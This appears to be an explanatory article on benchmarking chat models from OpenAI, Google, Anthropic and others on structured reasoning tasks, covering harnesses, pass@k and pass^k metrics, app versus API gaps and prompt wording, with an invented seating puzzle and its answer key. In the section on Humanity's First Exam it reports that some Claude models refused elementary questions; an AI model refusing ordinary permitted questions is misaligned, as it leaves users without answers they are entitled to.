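# Comparing AI vendors' chat models on the same structured reasoning task

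## What is being compared when several vendors' models get the same task?

A chat model is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that its maker has tuned on a large amount of text. OpenAI offers chat models through ChatGPT, Anthropic through Claude, Google through Gemini and xAI through Grok. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers competing models. Researchers, buyers and journalists often want to know which model is best. A common way to find out is to give every model the same set of questions and rank the models by the share they answer correctly.

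Official guidance on how to do this is recent. NIST, the US standards agency, released a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment in January 2026. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that July.

### One item and its answer key

A structured reasoning task is a set of questions that need several reasoning steps and have answers in a fixed form, so that a program can check each answer against a key. Here is a small invented question of this kind:

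> Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev sit in a row of four seats, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Ben sits immediately to the right of Ana. Dev sits somewhere to the left of Chloe. Dev and Chloe are not neighbours. Who sits where? Reply only with a JSON object that gives a name for each seat number.

JSON is a plain-text format for data that programs can read. The answer key is:

`{"1": "Dev", "2": "Ana", "3": "Ben", "4": "Chloe"}`

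Ana and Ben sit next to each other. If they had seats 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, the two remaining seats would be side by side, which the last clue rules out. So Ana and Ben have the middle seats, and Dev, who is to the left of Chloe, has seat 1. Only this seating fits all the clues, so someone who picked at random among the 24 possible seatings would be right about 4% of the time.

That puzzle is one *item*. Suppose a test has 50 of them. A *trial* is one independent attempt by a model at one item, and a *run* is one pass through all 50, so four runs give 200 trials per model. If a model's answers match the key in 170 of those trials, its *accuracy* is 170/200, or 85%. Many papers call this figure pass@1. The *harness* is the code and the choices that turn an item into a prompt, send it, read the answer and score it. A *deployment* is a model version reached through a particular route. For Claude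 Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Release notes* list the company's own interface and services on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

Testers like structured reasoning tasks because they can check answers against a key instead of judging how good they are. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares models on grid puzzles. A generator sets the size of each grid and the density of its clues. Every model gets the same five instances of each puzzle at each difficulty level, and a program checks the solutions.

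Free-form answers are much harder to mark. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) draws on 23,777 puzzles that people wrote for one another on a community website, with answers in ordinary words. Exact matching against the reference answer recognised only 45–60% of the correct answers, depending on the model. Such answers need a person or another language model to judge them, which introduces other errors.

Scoring even the seating puzzle takes some judgement. A model might give the right order in a sentence instead of JSON, or put two of the four people in the right seats, and the tester has to decide in advance how to score those answers. NAAIMES warns that deciding to automate scoring pulls testers towards abilities that a machine can easily score, which may not be the ones they set out to measure.

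### The system under test

A score on the seating puzzle depends on the whole process, from presenting the puzzle to marking the answer, and not just on the model's weights. A failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned badly.

| Part | What it is | What it could do to the seating puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, with its release date where there is one | A vendor's small model may fail where its large one succeeds |
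| Route | The chat app, the maker's programming interface or another company's cloud | A faulty host may return an empty or broken answer |
| System prompt | Instructions that reach the model before the user's message | An instruction to be friendly may put chatty text around the JSON |
| Reasoning effort | A vendor setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers | At a low setting the model may not test each position for Ana and Ben |
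| Tools | Web search, running code and the like | A model that can run code can simply try all 24 seatings |
| Output limit | The most text a response may contain, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words) | Long reasoning may use up the allowance before the JSON appears |
| Scoring code | The part of the harness that finds the answer and marks it | One script accepts "Seat 1: Dev" and another rejects it |

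The harness alone can change a model's score considerably. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that published scores for LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, include both 63.7 and 48.8 because of differences in the harness. Output limits also cause problems. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on a set of 198 science questions. Several hosts allow fewer, so Epoch dropped them from that test.

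The share of a model's failures that comes from these other parts varies. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from a team at Google, gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, some in text and some with images, with six trials each. Of the 5,823 failed trials, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, 2% hit the output limit before an answer appeared, and 0.1% were faults in the harness. So most failures are wrong answers, at least in a careful test, but the rest were spread unevenly across vendors. Only Anthropic's models refused, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 hit the output limit on 2% of its trials. These differences can decide which of two models with close scores ranks higher.

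The headline "ChatGPT against Claude" specifies none of the seven parts in the table, not even the version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as it stood in December 2026, users on the free plan get GPT-5.6 Luna. Plus subscribers who select GPT-6 get GPT-6 Sol, and the Pro plans add GPT-6 Pro, which runs on a larger model, GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance are switched automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking, so a tester who types in puzzles by hand could start with one model and finish with another. Gemini's models also depend on the plan. Google's *Get more out of Gemini* lists a Flash-Lite model for free users and Gemini 4 Argon only for paying customers.

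In Kelly and colleagues' results, OpenAI's models finished both first and 17th of the 18, with accuracies of 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 74.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 93.4%. A journalist could report that OpenAI beats Anthropic, or the reverse, depending on which two rows of the table they compared.

Some testers of chat apps respond to this problem by claiming less about which model they tested. *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* (2026) labels its groups by plan, such as "ChatGPT Plus", because vendors do not always disclose the model behind the plan. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (2026) gives model names for four of its five chatbots but not for Microsoft's Copilot, which did not show one. These labels are accurate, but anyone who repeats the test a few months later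 cannot know whether the same model is answering.

A full description can be short. Kelly and colleagues sent each question as a single message, with no system prompt and no tools. They left the settings that control randomness at each vendor's default and listed the reasoning effort beside each model's name. These details and the scoring method cover most of the table.

### Best at what?

Suppose model A gets 92% on the 50 seating puzzles and model B gets 86%. People draw at least three conclusions from a result like that, and those conclusions need very different amounts of evidence.

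The most modest claim is that model A is better than model B *on these 50 puzzles*. To support it, the tester needs to use the same puzzles and scoring for both models, and to run enough trials that one lucky run does not decide the result. Few readers, however, care about those particular puzzles.

Usually they care whether A is better *on this kind of task*. The 50 puzzles are then a sample of the similar puzzles the tester might have written, and how well they represent that wider set depends on how many there are and how the tester chose them. Statisticians distinguish benchmark accuracy, the expected accuracy on exactly these items, from generalized accuracy, the expected accuracy on the wider set.

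There is a gap between the two even for near-identical questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in families of four that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout but keep the same logic. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake in a family, it usually did so on just one of the four questions (in 61% to 85% of such families, depending on the model) and got the other three right every time. So a model that seats Ana and Ben correctly could still fail the same puzzle with other names.

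The tester also has to say what kind of task the items represent. The same 50 items could represent four-seat puzzles, ordering puzzles of any size, or "logical reasoning", and a claim about logical reasoning is much broader than one about four-seat puzzles. NAAIMES advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits what they may claim afterwards.

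The boldest conclusion is that A's maker is *the best vendor*. Supporting it requires evidence about several models from each company, on many kinds of task, and a decision about which model represents the company. The flagship may not score highest. In the results of Kelly and colleagues, Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 96.8% and its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, 95.6%. That difference is small enough to be luck, but it would still change which model a tester entered for Google. The best vendor can also depend on price and date, since a company can lead among expensive models and trail among cheap ones, and vendors release new models every few weeks.

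Results from fifty seating puzzles can support a claim about how the models perform on those puzzles. They provide some evidence about that kind of task, but almost none about the vendors. Some published comparisons are careful about how far their results generalize. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* (2026) put 61 health questions to five chatbots, and its conclusion states that the findings "do not establish stable model rankings".

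### Chat app or programming interface

A tester can type the seating puzzle into the chat app, the website or phone program that ordinary users see. The tester can also send it from a program through an application programming interface (API), which passes text to the model and returns the raw reply. Most published benchmark scores come from APIs, because a program can send thousands of questions that way and the tester controls more of the settings.

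The app adds layers that the tester cannot fully see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, which the company updates from time to time. These updates do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of this prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search off, and keeps the other versions private. The model name on the screen is also only weak evidence of which model is answering. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* (2026), which tested five apps, cautions that such labels are not verified identifiers.

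In a Stanford study, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, through both the app and the closest matching API model. They ran each question five times, opened a new chat each time, switched off memory and (where they could) tools, and submitted the app and API versions within seconds of each other. All seven systems scored lower in the app than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

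GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, is the closest thing in the study to a structured reasoning task. The average gap on it was smaller, with scores of 98.7% through the API and 97.0% in the app. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 98.3% through the API but 93.3% in the app, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly the same in both.

The gap between app and API scores differs from system to system, which changes the rankings. Wang and colleagues compared the order of the seven systems in the app with their order through the API, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average over the nine benchmarks was 0.52. On GSM8K it was 0.07, because the scores are so close that small shifts change the order. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through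 the API but had no lead in the app.

Copying the app's settings into the API mostly failed to reproduce the app's results. With publicly circulated copies of the system prompts, the average size of the gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4 across the five models for which such copies existed (this figure ignores direction, so it is larger than the 3.4 above). Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy. The cause of the gap is unclear. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the app and the API were running the same weights, so some of the gap may come from comparing different models. The data date from March to May 2026, and the vendors have since released newer models.

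Models do not always do worse in the app than through the API. GPT-5.3 Instant did better in the app on a benchmark of social bias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which measured harmful and helpful behaviour in conversation rather than accuracy, found more harmful behaviour through the API for ChatGPT-4o and more in the app for ChatGPT-5. A tester therefore cannot estimate an app score by subtracting a few points from the API score.

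Which route to test depends on who will use the results. A journalist writing for ChatGPT Plus subscribers should test the app on that plan and accept that some of the system will stay hidden. A company that plans to build a model into its own software should test through the API and the host it intends to use, because the app's system prompt won't apply there.

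## How far apart are the leading vendors' models on one fixed task?

Humanity's First Exam, Google's test of elementary questions, is the most detailed current comparison of this kind. It covers 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but none from xAI or DeepSeek. The three vendors' best models are within 4.4 percentage points of one another when each model gets one try at a question, but the gap grows to 18.7 points when a model has to be right 16 times out of 16. Both figures come from the same set of answers.

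### How the exam works

The exam's 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. Of these questions, 316 come with an image and 228 are text only. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

To check that the questions were easy, Kelly and colleagues had four people try each original without tools, and kept only the questions that at least three people solved. On the final set of originals, the people answered correctly 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models beat that figure on a single try, although they also had to answer the variants, which the people never saw.

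Each model attempted every question six times, for a total of 3,264 trials per model. The scores below are for the highest reasoning effort tested, and the models rank differently at lower settings. The scores probably understate how well the models do on easy everyday questions, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong.

Google built and ran the exam, and one of its own models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked it by comparing each answer with the reference answer. An OpenAI model came first, which is evidence against gross favouritism, but Gemini could still have marked other Gemini models slightly more leniently, a risk that Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. As a check, they had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review one answer marked wrong for every question that a model had failed. From these reviews, they estimated that about 3% of the answers marked wrong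 might have been right. The check covered only rejected answers, so it could not find wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

### Right at least once, or right every time

Suppose a model gets c of its n trials at a question right. Its pass@1 on that question is c/n. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials is correct, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k are correct. The formulas use C(a, b), the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a:

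```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Say a model solves the seating puzzle in five of six trials. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to pick four of those six trials. Every such group contains at least one correct answer, since only one of the six was wrong, so pass@4 is 1. Only five of the 15 groups leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Here are all the possible results for one question:

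| Correct trials out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are rough estimates for any single question. If the model's true success rate is 5/6, its chance of four correct answers in a row is 48%, not 33%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a run of all successes or all failures does not prove that the true success rate is exactly one or zero. Averaging over 544 questions evens out much of this error.

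The family versions apply the same idea to four related questions at once. *Family pass^4* is the product of the four questions' pass^4 values, and it estimates the chance that all 16 trials (four per question) are correct. *Family pass@4* is the chance that at least one of the 16 is correct. If a model gets three questions in a family right every time and the fourth in five of six trials, it has answered 23 of 24 trials correctly (96%), but its family pass^4 is only 33%. If it always fails the fourth question, its family pass^4 is zero. Family pass@4 is 100% in both cases.

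The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a pass^4 of 97.5% on single questions, so it gets about one in forty easy questions wrong at least once over repeated tries. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, puts this figure at roughly one in thirteen, but that is the proportion for question families, each of which needs 16 correct answers.

### Why the gap depends on the measure

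The next table gives the highest score on each measure among each vendor's models. The last two columns show, in percentage points, the gap between the highest and lowest of those three scores and the gap across all 18 models.

| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Gap between vendors' best | Gap across all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% | 4.4 | 29.1 |
| pass@4 | 98.4% | 97.9% | 95.3% | 3.1 | 14.8 |
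| pass^4 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 91.5% | 6.0 | 44.9 |
| family pass@4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.5 |
| family pass^4 | 92.4% | 85.8% | 73.7% | 18.7 | 73.8 |

The gap between individual models can widen even more. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 points on family pass^4, because small error rates compound. A model that is right 99% of the time, independently on each trial, gets 16 in a row right 85% of the time (0.99^16). At 95% per trial, the figure is 44%, so a four-point difference on a single trial becomes a 41-point difference over 16 trials.

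Real errors compound less than this because they cluster on particular questions. If errors fell at random, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 of 97.8% would give a family pass^4 of about 70%, and Opus 5.5's 91.2% would give 23%. The actual figures are 92.4% and 63.0%. Repeating a question often produces the same result, so four tries at one question are a much easier test than four independent questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case. Its pass@4 (97.9%) and pass^4 (97.5%) are almost equal, so it gets the same result on all four tries for nearly every question.

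Errors on different questions in a family are much closer to independent. Raising each model's pass^4 to the fourth power, which assumes errors on the four questions are independent, predicts a family score of 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 59% for Opus 5.5, only a few points below their actual scores. Much of the widening gap between these two models therefore comes from the variants rather than the repeats.

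The 29-point gap on family pass^4 also looks less dramatic as a ratio. Opus 5.5 failed 8.8% of its trials, some by refusing to answer, and GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2%, a ratio of four to one. On family pass^4, they fall short of a perfect score by 37.0 and 7.6 points, a ratio of about five to one. The relative difference was already large on individual trials, and it is mostly just easier to see in percentage points on family pass^4.

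### Which measure suits which use

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need consistent results. Pass@4 suits a programmer who can test each candidate solution, and so might ask for four and keep one that works. It is less useful to someone who can't tell which of the four answers is right. Pass@1 suits a person who asks once and acts on the reply. Pass^k suits a company that has a model process forms unattended and pays for every mistake. If the forms vary in wording or layout, the family version fits better.

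A pass^k score depends on k, however, and few users need exactly 16 correct answers. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds 75% of the time, which succeeds on three trials in a row only 42% of the time. With a large enough k, any model that sometimes fails will score close to zero. A family pass^4 of 63% therefore does not mean that Opus 5.5 fails 37% of the time in ordinary use.

On Humanity's First Exam, the models rank in almost the same order by pass@1 as by family pass^4. Apart from a tie, only two neighbouring pairs swap places. The choice of metric matters more on other tests. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 older models on 100 programming problems, with five runs each. With the more detailed of its two prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly higher average pass rate than Claude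 Sonnet 4.5 (53.8% against 52.8%), but Sonnet solved 43% of the problems in all five runs and Gemini only 36%. Differences like this are most likely among mid-scoring models, because models that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail have less room to vary.

The reversals can be larger on long tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20, solving 46.9% of the tasks in all 20 trials. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, solving 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but it solved only 17.6% every time. A buyer choosing by pass@20 alone would pick a model poorly suited to unattended work.

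The gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently is also wider on harder tasks. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models fill in auditors' worksheets, with eight runs per task. The best model passed 69% of the time on a single attempt and 44% of the time on all eight. Many papers on AI agents report only the single-attempt pass rate (pass@1), often from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

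### Which places in the ranking are secure

Here is the full ranking by family pass^4. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how much the scores might change if the team had drawn different families of the same kind. They do not account for marking errors or different settings.

| Rank | Model | Vendor | pass@1 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 97.8% ±1.5 | 92.4% ±4.3 |
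| 2 | GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 97.3% ±1.5 | 86.9% ±5.2 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 96.8% ±1.5 | 85.8% ±5.8 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96.8% ±1.6 | 83.4% ±5.8 |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 95.6% ±1.7 | 80.5% ±6.4 |
| 6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 96.1% ±1.7 | 79.1% ±6.4 |
| 7 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 94.1% ±2.1 | 76.6% ±6.8 |
| 8 | GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 94.7% ±2.1 | 76.4% ±6.9 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 93.4% ±2.2 | 73.7% ±7.3 |
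| 10 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 92.5% ±2.4 | 68.9% ±7.5 |
| 11 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 91.7% ±2.4 | 67.6% ±7.7 |
| 12 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 91.2% ±2.6 | 63.0% ±7.6 |
| 13 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 87.1% ±3.2 | 56.8% ±8.1 |
| 14 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 85.7% ±3.1 | 49.7% ±8.0 |
| 15 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 83.8% ±3.4 | 44.7% ±8.0 |
| 16 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 83.6% ±3.3 | 41.6% ±7.9 |
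| 17 | GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 74.8% ±4.1 | 25.6% ±6.7 |
| 18 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 68.7% ±4.4 | 18.6% ±6.0 |

If two models' intervals do not overlap, the difference between them is very unlikely to be luck. On family pass^4, GPT-6.2 Astra's interval runs from about 88% to 97%, which overlaps with the intervals of the next three models and lies above all the others. The intervals of the models in places 2 to 8 all overlap with one another, so their exact order means little. Claude Haiku 5.5 in 16th place and GPT-6 Luna in 17th are the only neighbours in the table whose intervals do not overlap.

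Among the vendors' best models, GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on both measures. Astra also leads Gemini 4 Neon, but their intervals overlap. Neon's interval overlaps with Fable 5.2's too, but only by about a point. Overlap does not show that two models are equally good. All the models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could reveal differences that these intervals don't show.

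### Differences within one vendor's range

The gap between a vendor's strongest and weakest models is often much larger than the gap between the vendors' best models. On family pass^4, Google's models range from 18.6% to 85.8% and OpenAI's from 25.6% to 92.4%, a spread of about 67 points each. Anthropic's range from 41.6% to 73.7%. The three vendors' best models are within 18.7 points of each other. For this kind of task, switching from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lowers the score far more than switching from Neon to Claude Fable 5.2.

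These ranges depend on which models the team included. Google's seven entries include small, fast models from earlier versions. Its four Gemini 4 models score between 68.9% and 85.8%, a 17-point range, slightly less than the gap between the vendors' best models. Anthropic's narrower range may also reflect the choice of entries, since the table has no Anthropic model as weak as Flash-Lite.

OpenAI ranks first by vendors' best models, followed by Google and Anthropic, but Anthropic ranks first by their weakest models, followed by OpenAI and Google. Claude Haiku 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Luna is one of the clearest differences in the results.

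### Smaller gaps on professional tests

The leading models scored closer together on other tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* collects results from early 2026 on professional tasks. On TaxEval v2, a set of more than 1,500 tax questions, the top 15 models scored between 74% and 77%. Their scores spanned 3.5 points on reading mortgage tax certificates, 4 on legal reasoning and 5 on long credit agreements. But the top 15 were spread over about 11 points on questions about court decisions and 13 on the work of a junior financial analyst. The report's summary says that "as little as 3 percentage points" separate the top 15, but that figure fits TaxEval v2 better than the other tests.

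For comparison, the top 15 models on Humanity's First Exam span 14 points on pass@1. A top-15 list leaves out the weakest models, so it makes the field look closer than it is. The size of this effect depends on how many models took the test.

The survey also reports scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. DeepSeek's best model was 79 points behind Anthropic's, which means losing about 61% of the time. The scores reflect which answers people prefer on questions they choose, so they do not measure accuracy on a fixed task.

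A narrow range of scores can also reflect the test more than the models. Among the top 15 models on TaxEval v2, OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 74.5%, and its much later GPT-5.2 scored 75.8%. If a year of development raises a score by little more than a point, the test probably does not measure much of what improved, so it could also miss real differences between vendors.

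## Should every model get the same prompt, and how much does the wording matter?

When only a few points separate two models, rewording the prompt can reverse their order if it helps one more than the other. Kelly and colleagues sent all 18 models exactly the same text. A tester could instead look for the prompt that works best with each model. Both designs can be fair, but they measure different things and may rank different models first.

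### One prompt for all, or one for each

With identical prompts, every model gets the same instructions and question, down to the punctuation, so the score measures how well each model performs with that particular text. This design suits a journalist whose readers will type a question once without refining it. It is also the easiest to repeat.

A shared prompt may happen to suit one model better than the others. A tester who wrote and debugged the instructions on Claude has in effect tuned them for Claude, even if every model then gets the same words. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), a review of earlier studies, reports that the best prompt templates do not carry over from one model to another, even within a single model family.

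Testers who tune prompts look for a good one for each model, then compare the models at their best. A program called an optimiser can do the search by trying out changed instructions or added examples on practice questions. Tuning is closer to what a company does when it picks one model and adjusts the prompt to it before launch. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) call this the application-centric approach in *Optimization before Evaluation*, and they call using one fixed prompt the model-centric approach.

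The main danger of tuning prompts is putting more effort into one model's prompt than into the others'. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows how far this can distort a ranking of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. Any of six models could reach first place, or close to it, when it got its best prompt and the others got their worst. The ranking still changed, though less, when the others kept their default prompts. A vendor that tunes the prompt for its own model and tests its rivals with a standard one creates this second situation, even if it means no harm.

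Equal effort means using the same starting prompt, optimiser, number of attempts and practice questions for every model. The practice questions must not come from the test, or the prompt may be fitted to the test's answers. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) kept practice and test questions separate when comparing six models on seven benchmarks. Treating every model the same way can still favour some of them. Sadjoli and colleagues used GPT-4o to suggest prompt improvements for all five of their models, and its suggestions may have suited some better than others.

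Both studies found that tuning the prompts changed the models' ranking. In Aali and colleagues' results, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model got the prompt that worked best for it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt but trailed it 78.4% to 80.6% when each had its best prompt. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error of about three points on each score. The change was much larger on a test of medical calculations, where o3 Mini's 13-point lead (34.0% to 21.0%) became a virtual tie (34.7% to 35.3%).

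Most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason step by step, which raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%. The optimisers' further searching raised it only to 66.3%. o3 Mini, which already reasons before it answers, gained least. An identical prompt that leaves no room for reasoning therefore puts some models at a disadvantage, and a tester can fix that by asking for step-by-step reasoning, without any tuning.

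Sadjoli and colleagues measured the change in order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one reverses the other. The average over eight datasets was 0.23. Five models form ten pairs, so on average roughly six pairs kept their order and four swapped. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an open model with only 8 billion parameters ranked first after tuning. But the team did not repeat the optimisation to see how much the results vary, so some of these swaps may be due to chance in the search. The models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model.

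### Several wordings of each question

A tester can avoid relying on one prompt by writing several wordings with the same meaning, using all of them with every model, and reporting the mean and the spread. Suppose models A and B each get 50 seating puzzles, with three versions of the final instruction:

| Wording (invented example) | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who sits where?" | 92% | 86% | +6 |
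| "Work out the seating order." | 90% | 82% | +8 |
| "Name the person in each seat." | 82% | 84% | −2 |
| Mean | 88% | 84% | +4 |
| Highest minus lowest | 10 | 4 | |

A tester who used only the third wording would have ranked B first, by one puzzle. Averaged across the wordings, A leads by four points. A tester who tuned the prompts would probably choose the first wording for both models and find A six points ahead. The spread across wordings is also useful because it shows that A's score depends more on phrasing than B's does.

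Three wordings are still a small sample of the ways to ask. Leads of 6, 8 and −2 average 4, with a standard error of about 3, so three new wordings could easily produce a much smaller lead or none. The test also still contains only 50 puzzles, however many ways the tester phrases them.

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models with ten prompts for each question. It reports the mean, the range and a consistency rate, which is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree. If a model gives the same seating for the first two wordings of a puzzle and a different one for the third, only one of the three pairs agrees, so its rate on that puzzle is 33%. The rate doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so it can show instability that accuracy doesn't.

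On MMLU-Pro, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst prompts ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 points across models. Those figures exclude one prompt that sharply lowered every model's score. It required a single-letter reply, which may have stopped the models from working through the question, although Nalbandyan and colleagues do not explain the drop. Only some of the other prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the gaps reflect more than differences in phrasing.

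Rewording a question can easily change its meaning by accident. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) had GPT-4o reword 103 mathematical theorems. One type of rewording replaced connecting phrases such as "if and only if", and 47% of the 15 examples they audited were wrong. They caught these errors by looking for rewordings that most models failed after getting the original right. The same check on MathCheck, a published benchmark, found four faulty rewordings in 129 groups of questions. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. A person still needs to read the rewordings this check flags, since a rewording can be correct but harder than the original.

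Correct rewordings can also favour different models. When Thomas and Thomas swapped the two sides of an inequality, Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the time and GPT-4o never failed. When they replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Claude 6–8%. The mean over several wordings therefore depends on which types of rewording are included, so a tester should choose them before seeing any scores.

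The question families in Humanity's First Exam don't isolate the effect of wording, because the variants in a family can have different correct answers.

### How often wording changes the order

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from well-known benchmarks in ways meant to leave the correct answers unchanged. They added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines, gave the model a persona, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. They then compared how six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) ranked before and after each change. A single alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

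That figure counts any change in the ranking, so one swap between neighbours counts as much as a complete reversal. Six models form 15 pairs. If each pair had an independent 6.4% chance of swapping, at least one pair would swap 63% of the time. Many of the alterations are also rougher than anything a careful tester would send. The typo setting, for example, misspells each word with 50% probability.

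Paraphrases are closer to the choice a tester faces. GPT-4o produced them by changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure, or rewording without restriction. With no worked examples in the prompt, the rank correlation between the models' old and new orders averaged 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases, about what two swaps between neighbouring models would produce. It fell to 0.67 for added quotation marks and 0.63 for blank lines. The next table gives average accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percent, for the six open models and two commercial ones.

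| Model | Original | New vocabulary | New sentence structure | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 78.3 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
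| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

Only one pair of models changes places. Llama 3.3 70B leads Llama 3.1 70B by 1.7 points on the original questions and trails it by 1.0 to 1.5 points on all three paraphrases. The smallest Llama stays last by about 20 points whatever the wording. The order is less stable on individual benchmarks, the source of the 63% figure, than in these averages.

Wording can also change the gap between two models a lot without changing their order. Claude Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 doubles, from under 5 points to between 9 and 10, which matters to readers who care about the size of a lead. GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning here and might have been steadier with more, but more reasoning does not necessarily remove the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to reason step by step, it still lost an average of 2.4 points to typos, missing words and extra spaces,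 compared with 2.8 otherwise.

*MÖVE*, a German public-sector benchmark, seems at first to contradict the 63% figure. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had 15 models summarise 850 EU legal documents with three prompts, from a generic instruction to a detailed one that asked for four named sections. The median model's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.034 between its best and worst prompts. The best and worst models differed by 0.242, so the prompt effect was about 14% of the gap between models.

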